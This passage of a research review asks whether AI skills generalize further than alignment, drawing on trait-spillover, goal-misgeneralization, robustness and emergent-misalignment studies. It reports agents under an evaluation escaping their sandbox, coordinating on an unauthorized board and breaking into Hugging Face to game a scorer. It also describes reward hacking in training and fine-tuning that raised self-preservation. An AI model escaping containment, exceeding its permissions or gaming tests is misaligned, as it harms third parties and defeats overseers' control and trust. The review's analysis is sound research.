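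Even if the five dispositions shared a perfect common factor across models, we would not know whether to use 77 or 95 per cent. Suppose careful developers train all five to hold in 95 per cent of situations, and careless developers train all five to hold in 60 per cent. The five scores would be perfectly correlated across models. But within a single model, honesty might fail on tax questions and obedience on very long tasks, so the failures would rarely coincide.

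### Training one trait and measuring the others

Two papers from October 2026 test the links between dispositions more directly by changing one trait in a model and measuring the effect on many others.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, self-preservation and cooperation. They strengthened one trait at a time in four ways: with an instruction, with eight examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They used three models, though not every method on every model. For each trait $B$, they defined the spillover from trait $A$ as

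$$S(A\to B)=\text{score}_B(\text{after strengthening }A)-\text{score}_B(\text{before}),$$

after putting the scores on a common scale.

Changing one trait typically changed the others by about a quarter as much, whereas we would expect roughly equal changes if all the traits were one property and no change in the others if they were entirely separate. Among 19 of the traits, three factors accounted for about half the variation. One grouped power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy, another set caring and agreeableness against punitiveness and spite, and the third joined honesty and humility to cooperation and rule-based ethics. Self-preservation again belonged to none of them, so general improvements in a model's character might not change its attitude to its own survival, which affects whether it accepts shutdown.

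Fine-tuning for some good traits also strengthened bad ones. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim that it was sentient increased self-preservation. The researchers then tried several ways to predict how fine-tuning for one trait would affect others. In the table, 1 means a method perfectly predicted which effects were larger, and 0 means its predictions had no relation to the size of the effects.

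| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on the other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

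The average effect of training on other traits predicts much of the effect of training on a given trait, without any information about that trait. Hunter and colleagues call this shared change "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, almost any training made the model care less about the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. The drift moved it back toward what it was before it was trained as an assistant. So dispositions can weaken together simply because developers added them at the same stage and further training erodes them all. That would make them fail together after fine-tuning, but it wouldn't make them fail in the same new situations without further training.

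The researchers ran each combination only once. They also couldn't write training answers that showed only one trait, since a cooperative answer also has a tone and reflects a view of the user. Some of the spillover may therefore come from the examples rather than from a connection between traits inside the model.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and trained copies of four open models on one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they used 4,000 pairs of answers per value to teach the model to prefer the answer that fitted the value better. They also fine-tuned a copy on sample answers for each of the 66 values. They then tested all these models in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict.

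Let $a$ be how closely a model follows some other value before the training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how closely it follows that value afterwards. The effect of the training is

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

If training on kindness raised a model's honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, $G$ would be 0.5, because half the remaining gap to 1 would have closed. If honesty fell to 0.3 instead, $G$ would be −0.5, because the model would have lost half its initial honesty.

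Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar the two values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was nearly useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Among measures based on the models' internal activity, including persona vectors, the best reached 0.45. No measure that treats the two values symmetrically could have exceeded about 0.89. So people's use of one word, "alignment", for both honesty and accepting shutdown is very little evidence about whether training a model in one will improve the other.

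The test can show which values rise and fall together, but it probably can't reveal a general factor. Every scenario sets two values against each other, so a model that scores higher on one usually scores lower on the other, and training could hardly raise scores on all 66 values at once.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted text that contradicted the trained values into the model's side of the conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. The values tended to hold up better in sets whose persona vectors were more similar (correlation 0.43). A bundle of dispositions may therefore be sturdier if the model represents them as similar.

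### Are capabilities a bundle too?

Capabilities are also a bundle. Petrova and Burden cite a study of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three separate factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling). They also cite a study of 591 models in which a general factor explained 66 per cent of the variation, close to the 60 per cent they found for alignment. Skills can also be very uneven within a single subject, as with the model that could judge Hamiltonian cycles but not write them.

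Alignment seems more like a bundle than capability does, partly because we in effect judge capability by a model's best skills and alignment by its worst disposition. We call a model a capable programmer if it writes excellent software, even if it plans holidays badly, but we don't call an honest model aligned if it seeks power.

A fairer comparison would divide capability into parts too. Closing a hospital's accounts takes several skills, such as reading invoices, applying tax rules and spotting duplicate payments. If the job needs five skills, each of which works in 95 per cent of new hospitals, and their failures are independent, the model can do the whole job in about 77 per cent of them, the same figure as for five independent dispositions. With equal numbers and success rates, capability generalizes further only if the skills fail together more often than the dispositions do.

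Evans points out that, even if the arithmetic is the same, developers want one quite particular form of alignment, which Anthropic's constitution takes about a hundred pages to describe, whereas almost any departure from it is bad. He expects training on narrow good behaviour to spread to other good behaviour, much as training on insecure code spreads to other bad behaviour. But a model that became generally kinder and more ethical could still strike the wrong balance between following instructions and refusing them.

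## How does the claim differ from goal misgeneralization?

A system that does badly in a new situation may have lost its competence, which researchers call capability misgeneralization, or it may be competently doing the wrong thing, which they call goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills in the new situation but stops behaving well. Each case of this is an event in one trained system, whereas the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is about what generally happens.

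### Two kinds of failure

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent moves around a simulated world and earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it has to discover. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is capability misgeneralization. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept losing points, although it could see its score. This is goal misgeneralization, and the agent scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

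Incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving its model of the world should make it more competent. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition for agents that learn from rewards. They compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through its environment. Either the agent was pursuing a goal, represented by a reward function $R$, or it was a "device" that followed a fixed rule $d$ without optimizing anything:

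$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are the prior probabilities of each goal and each rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but its paths look purposeful, meaning that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

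Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any system that learns. In the new setting, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it would need little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The system doesn't need to represent the other goal internally or want to pursue it. But its training feedback must have been correct. If the feedback rewarded the wrong thing, they call the problem specification gaming.

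### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends early if the character hits an obstacle or runs out of time.

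Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents still dodged enemies and got over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

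An agent can pick up many coins without aiming for them, because they often lie in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

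Varying the coin's position in training mostly solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly, and more variation helped further. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

A small amount of variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The original CoinRun training used 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Developers have to know, or guess, which features to vary.

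### From one event to a general tendency

CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralization can happen to an agent whose reward was correct, but not how often it happens. Shah and colleagues say that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they change. Kumar, one of Shah's coauthors, called such demonstrations weak evidence in a list of sixteen arguments.

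More demonstrations of goal misgeneralization would not establish the general claim, because the definition covers only cases in which the skill survived. If a hundred agents were moved to new levels, forty might die or get stuck on the way to the coin, and five might skilfully run past it. Those five would be cases of goal misgeneralization, but agents would have kept the right goal and lost the skill eight times as often as the reverse. To support a general tendency, researchers have to count both kinds of failure after the same changes.

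The main CoinRun results do not include this count. Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents died or got stuck on levels where the coin was typically at the end, as in training, but they measured goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. Moving the coin was also bound to test the goal more than the skill, because the jumps and enemies stayed much the same. Turning the picture upside down, as Shah and colleagues did with the spheres, would probably have made the skill fail first. So whether the skill or the goal generalizes further depends partly on which change the researchers choose.

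The claim can also be true without goal misgeneralization. The bookkeeping model might keep its skill in hospitals but report mistakes there erratically, in no pattern that fits another goal. Its skill would generalize further than its honesty, but it would not be competently pursuing a different goal. Training might also have rewarded flattering accounts from the start. That would support the acquisition claim, that training produces skills more reliably than the intended values, but Shah and colleagues would call it specification gaming.

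### Which goal did the agent have?

Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on which goal we attribute to the system. An agent that runs past the coin may be trying to go right or to reach the wall. It may also have no concept of the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was aiming for the end wall or just moving right by building levels in which it could pass through the wall. It did so in all 114 cases where it got that far, and kept going right, which suggests that the wall was not its goal. But the agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the agent went through the wall, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the actor's moves and the critic's estimates favoured different things, neither of which was the coin.

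If the agent can't distinguish a coin from the rest of the image, its failure looks more like incompetence. Langosco and colleagues would still call it goal misgeneralization, because the agent acts purposefully and gets little reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether a little tuning would teach this agent to fetch coins. Training with 2 per cent of coins in random places shows that a new agent can learn to fetch them, but not how quickly an agent that already ignores coins would learn.

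The intended goal can be as unclear as the learned one. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training rewards fit both a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow things, so the agent generalized correctly if the designers wanted yellow things and failed only if they wanted lines.

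### Failures built on purpose

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary between the two categories in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built language models designed to fail to generalize in chosen ways. They labeled each multiple-choice question A or B and wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of answers from each, a small Gemma model answered as each character about half the time.

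They describe such a model as a mixture of policies $\pi_i$, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability of using policy $i$. Reinforcement learning should increase the weights of the policies that earn the most reward in training, whatever those policies do elsewhere. The researchers then trained the model only on A questions, rewarding correct answers. After this training, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

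The model could answer the same questions under the other label, so a score of zero doesn't show incompetence. Shah and colleagues' definition would probably count this as goal misgeneralization, since the behaviour fits the goal of answering A questions and refusing B questions, though a refusal is harder to describe as competent pursuit of a wrong goal. In another version, the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. To do this reliably, a model has to work out the right answer first.

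More varied training doesn't always fix failures of this kind. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model on questions marked 2025, it improved on those but still did badly on questions marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions improved its performance on those but not on 2027 questions. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few examples of the missing kind corrected the agent's behaviour much more widely. However, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the narrow behaviour into their models. They offer the results as proof that such failures are possible, and don't expect natural failures to resemble them closely.

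### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious recent case happened outside a research demonstration, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures skill at exploiting software flaws. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined its investigation.

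Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were just completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating. METR's later findings contradict this. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions more. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

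One interpretation is that the agents had the wrong goal. OpenAI wanted them to demonstrate a skill, but they very competently pursued a score. This resembles CoinRun, but whether it fits Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how we describe the intended goal. If the goal was to solve the task, the definition excludes cases where the task was impossible, because the agents weren't capable of solving it. If the goal was to try within the rules and admit failure, the agents were presumably capable of that but did something else.

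Alternatively, the agents may have had an acceptable goal, which was to pass the test as asked, but lacked restraint in pursuing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but they could also be described as pursuing those tasks too single-mindedly. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the models can show restraint in some settings, which would fit the reach claim. But the results were preliminary, and following an explicit instruction to stay within bounds is different from staying within them unprompted.

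The third interpretation is that the agents pursued what training had rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. One training task rewarded an agent for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. Training also rewarded agents for breaking out of their intended tools when those tools were missing or broken, and this behaviour increased during one of the runs. OpenAI therefore calls the incident reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

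This evidence makes the incident a poor example of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback. Shah and colleagues faced the same problem with InstructGPT, an early chatbot that gave advice on shoplifting. They suspected that it learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded harmful answers too, so Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

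Rewarded cheating doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent pursuing only its own reward. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from training in which they worked together through an approved tool. If so, they carried a useful behavior into a setting where nobody wanted it, and further rewards then strengthened it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a wrongly specified goal and goal misgeneralization can occur together, and the incident probably involved both.

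The agents' skills clearly worked in a situation that their developers hadn't planned for. But judging by the evidence about training, their respect for limits had weakened before the test began, so the incident supports the acquisition claim better than the reach claim. That evidence comes from OpenAI alone, because METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The 700 agents also aren't independent cases, because they ran on two models and influenced one another. A more informative experiment would train the same models without rewarding cheating, then give them the same impossible tasks.

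## How does the claim differ from ordinary robustness to new data?

Machine-learning researchers call a model robust if it keeps working well on data unlike its training data. They had ways to define and measure robustness before Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2022 essays. If misbehaviour in new situations is the same sort of failure, the same tools should work for it, and the claim about capabilities and alignment may be a special case of a familiar problem.

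### The standard account

Camelyon17 is a collection of images of breast cancer tissue. A model classifies each small patch of a slide by whether it contains any tumour. Researchers train the model on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another, where staff stain and photograph the tissue differently.

Let $P$ be the distribution of images and correct answers in the training hospitals, and $Q$ the distribution in the new one. For a model $h$, an image $x$ and its correct answer $y$, the risk is the average loss:

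$$R_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the risk is the error rate. The usual measure of lost robustness is the gap $R_Q(h)-R_P(h)$. A model that is wrong about 5 per cent of patches from the training hospitals and 30 per cent from the new one has a gap of 25 percentage points. A small gap doesn't always mean a model is accurate, since one that guesses everywhere has no gap.

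In this example, a different stain changes how the image looks but not whether it shows a tumour. Researchers call this covariate shift. The frequencies of the inputs change ($P(x)\neq Q(x)$), but the right answer to each input stays the same ($P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$). A change in the tax rules is a different kind of shift, because it changes the right answer to the same question.

Theory alone doesn't reveal much about how large the gap will be. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the classical guarantee, which limits the difference between a model's two accuracies to the distance between the distributions:

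$$|\text{acc}_P(h)-\text{acc}_Q(h)|\le d(P,Q)$$

One such distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any single event. If the new hospital uses a stain that none of the others use, the event "this slide has that stain" has probability 0 under $P$ and 1 under $Q$. The distance is then 1, so the guarantee is consistent with any accuracy.

### Underspecification

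Miller and colleagues trained many models on Camelyon17. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital. Testing the models on more slides from the training hospitals would not have distinguished them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from $P$. If those models differ on $Q$, the developers' success there depends partly on luck. To show this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets, for example, the starting weights.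 Their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs (standard deviation about 0.1 points) and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones (standard deviation 2.4 points). A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong cue. One skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training pictures, so every model that trained well on them would tend to use the marks, whatever its random seed.

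Both kinds of failure have counterparts in the argument about AI goals. Yudkowsky's point that many goals agree with the loss function throughout training but differ elsewhere describes underspecification. Ratings that reward flattery are more like the ink, since the model that fits them best is a flatterer. But skills are underspecified too, as the pixelated photographs show. The acquisition claim, that training produces general skills more reliably than the intended values, must therefore mean that training determines values less tightly than skills. Researchers could test this by training the same language model fifty times and comparing how much the copies' skills and dispositions vary in new situations. D'Amour and colleagues did part of this test and found that language models differing only in their seeds relied on gender stereotypes to quite different degrees.

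### Accuracy on the line

For many shifts, a model's accuracy on new data is much more predictable than it is on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on $Q$ against its accuracy on $P$. They first applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent so that a rise from 98 to 99 covers more distance than a rise from 50 to 51. On the new scale, the points often lay close to a straight line.

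One of the closest fits came from 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original. The line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation between models. In several such tests, training for longer, using more data or changing the model's size moved it along the line but not off it. So a developer who improves a model on familiar data can often expect a predictable improvement on the new data too.

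There are exceptions besides Camelyon17's scattered results. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks for different lengths of time. Among versions of the same network, those that did slightly better in the training hospitals often did worse in the new one. They found the same inverse pattern, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. It can arise when a cue that helps on $P$ misleads on $Q$, such as a background that appears with cows in one set of pictures and with camels in the other. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the pattern because they mostly compared different network designs and sampled too little of the range of possible models.

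Mistakes in the training labels can also break the usual trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this for pictures of coloured digits when models trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The trend returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early. This may matter for alignment, because people's ratings of a model's answers contain many mistakes.

### Two gaps instead of one

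A study of tissue classifiers measures one gap. The reach claim, that a model's good dispositions hold in fewer situations than its skills do, compares two gaps in the same model. Let $R^A$ be the model's rate of misbehaviour and $R^C$ its rate of incompetence. One simple version of the reach claim is then

$$R^A_Q(h)-R^A_P(h)\;>\;R^C_Q(h)-R^C_P(h).$$

This is a difference of kind, though not a deep one, since it only applies the standard account twice.

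The acquisition claim fits the standard account less well. A model that learned to flatter its readers can have a high $R^A$ on both distributions, and so no gap between them, like the classifier that always guesses.

Another proposed difference between misalignment and poor robustness is that alignment can fail competently, but this is a difference of degree. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something difficult and did it well, whereas a classifier that misses a tumour has made a mistake. Yet the skin cancer classifier was also competent, because it was good at finding ink. These systems differ in how much they can do with the skill they keep. The classifier can only print the wrong word, while an agent can carry out a plan, and there are many systems in between. This difference has a large effect on how much harm a failure can do.

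### Labels and norms

Another proposed difference is that the right answer for a tissue classifier is a fact, recorded as a label, whereas the right answer for an aligned model depends on a norm. If two pathologists disagree about whether a slide contains tumour, further tests might settle it, but two raters who disagree about whether some advice is acceptable may already know all the relevant facts.

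The choice of norm can greatly affect the results. One of the studies of misbehaviour described below applied two rubrics for unsafe advice to the same 547,156 answers. Under one rubric, 25.4 per cent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 4.3 per cent under the other. The two classifications matched for 78.6 per cent of the answers, and nearly all the rest were unsafe only under the stricter rubric.

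Ordinary robustness also depends on people's choices. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that no correlation would hold in every possible distribution, so requiring a cue to work everywhere would make every cue spurious. Researchers therefore have to decide which shifts matter. A cue may work for photographs from another city but fail for those from another continent, and whether that is a defect depends on where people intend to use the model.

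Alignment differs in kind from ordinary robustness because what people want or accept helps determine the right answer. People's purposes determine which slides a tissue classifier should handle, but not whether a given slide contains tumour. The difference matters less once people have agreed on a rubric, because researchers can then treat judgements made with it as labels and calculate a gap in the usual way.

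### Rare failures

Finally, a few terrible failures may matter more than a good average. A model that behaves well in 99.99 per cent of situations might still sabotage a power station in one of the rest.

The formula for risk can allow for this by giving worse failures a higher loss. Suppose a small lapse has a loss of 1 and happens in 1 per cent of cases, while a disaster has a loss of a million and happens once in ten million cases. The lapses add 0.01 to the average loss and the disasters add 0.1, so the average depends mostly on the disasters.

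Measuring such rates is the harder problem. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand therefore takes roughly 30,000 tests without a failure, and one in ten million takes about 30 million. The tests must also resemble the situations in which the model will be used.

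But robustness researchers already look beyond average performance. In one of their tasks, classifying satellite images, Miller and colleagues scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of the same skin classifier differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. So the difference is mainly one of degree. It comes closest to a difference of kind when a single failure would be irreversible, because good average performance can't make up for such a failure.

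### Does distance from the training data predict misbehaviour?

Two papers from 2026 apply the ordinary tools to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model misbehaves more on questions close to its training questions. They trained six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, for a total of twelve combinations of model and data.

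They measured distance inside each model as it was before this training. Let $h(x)$ be the model's internal activity at the end of a question $x$, and let $\mu$ be the average of the same activity over the training questions. The distance is

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big),$$

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers then gave the trained models 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots, all of which a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

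The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answers tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance rose. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training rather than the questions. Distance also helped explain why some datasets cause more misbehaviour than others. When Li and colleagues rewrote chatty advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned but coherent answers changed a great deal, and it was lower for the code versions.

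The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the researchers sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The evil scores are also noisy. On 200 answers, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.60.

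Distance from the training data also failed as a predictor when Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end of them. These edits left the meaning almost unchanged but sometimes altered the answers drastically, and the average correlations with distance were between −0.23 and 0.07 in three models. The researchers got higher correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, by using a direction in the model's internal activity that they had fitted to earlier evil scores. Unlike distance, this method requires examples of the trained model's misbehaviour.

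These experiments concern the spread of a bad disposition. On distant questions, the models mostly kept their earlier good behaviour, so one could say that their original alignment generalized further than the harmful training did. The results don't show whether the original alignment generalizes as far as the models' skills, because Li and colleagues didn't measure how skill changes with distance.

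### Misbehaviour on the line

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues had found for accuracy. They trained five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In other runs, they trained them to be sycophantic about law or medicine. They then measured the same behaviour on other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs and finance.

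Let $p_P$ be the share of bad answers on the training subject and $p_Q$ the share on a new subject. The researchers fitted

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_Q)\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_P),$$

where the slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behaviour on the new subject rises with the behaviour on the old one. In all 14 pairs of subjects in their main analysis, a single line for all five models had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. For medicine and home repairs it was 0.97. The fit was also good under both of the rubrics that disagreed about how many answers were unsafe, so choosing a different norm changed the rates far more than it changed the pattern.

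Predicting a model that had not been used to fit the line was harder. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of 50 unsafe-advice tests, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than guessing the new model's average result every time would have. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours.

Changing the learning rate or other common settings mostly moved models along the line, as it does for accuracy. A developer who used these settings to reduce unsafe advice about home repairs would also weaken whatever the model was learning about medicine. Training only the last three layers made the slope shallower. In comparisons where at least half of the answers on the training subject were unsafe, the share of unsafe answers on new subjects was typically 28 percentage points lower than after training only the first three layers.

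Mukherjee and colleagues also trained one model on a skill, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. As before, its scores lay roughly on lines, with shallower slopes for later layers. So a skill and a harmful disposition responded similarly to the same intervention. This is evidence that both generalize through similar mechanisms, but it doesn't show which generalizes further, because reading comprehension scores and rates of unsafe advice are different quantities.

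Flattery spread more completely across subjects than unsafe advice did. A model trained to flatter people about law flattered them about finance and sport at nearly the same rate, and the choice of layers hardly mattered.

### Predicting misbehaviour from the data alone

Both papers predict behaviour by looking inside a model or testing it after training. Developers would like to know what a dataset will do before they train on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test with more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a failure such as deception. They scored forecasts by how often a case where the failure increased got a higher probability than one where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

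In Chen and colleagues' system, an AI auditor first judges how coherently and how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these judgements with how common the failure is in general and how often the target model already shows it. The system scored 0.80 on datasets it hadn't seen and models stronger than those it had learned from, while leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. However, the test measures misbehaviour only through multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions but showed little advantage in longer conversations.

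Training only on good examples can still make a model misaligned, so reading the data may not reveal the problem. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on 1,000 appropriate answers on topics such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent, depending on the model. Scores on broader alignment tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

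In a similar experiment about privacy, up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but good examples from the affected subject did. Bakman and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of the training and test questions were similar, so training on one kind changed the response to the other. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about distance. It is also covariate shift, because a question about cattle and a question about job applicants are different inputs, and the right answer to each stayed the same. The models had extended a pattern too far, as the cow detector did with grass.

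The ordinary tools therefore work fairly well for misbehaviour that researchers can test. All four studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and mostly scored single answers rather than long tasks like those of the agents at Hugging Face. Mukherjee and colleagues could relate results in medicine to results in home repairs only because they had already collected unsafe answers about home repairs. A hospital can supply a few hundred of its own slides to check a tissue classifier, but it is much harder to collect realistic cases in which a model has a chance to escape its operators' control.

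## Is a gain in capability itself a distribution shift?

In most of the robustness studies, researchers trained a model and then changed the questions without changing the model. A gain in capability changes the model itself, and the model may face different situations as a result.

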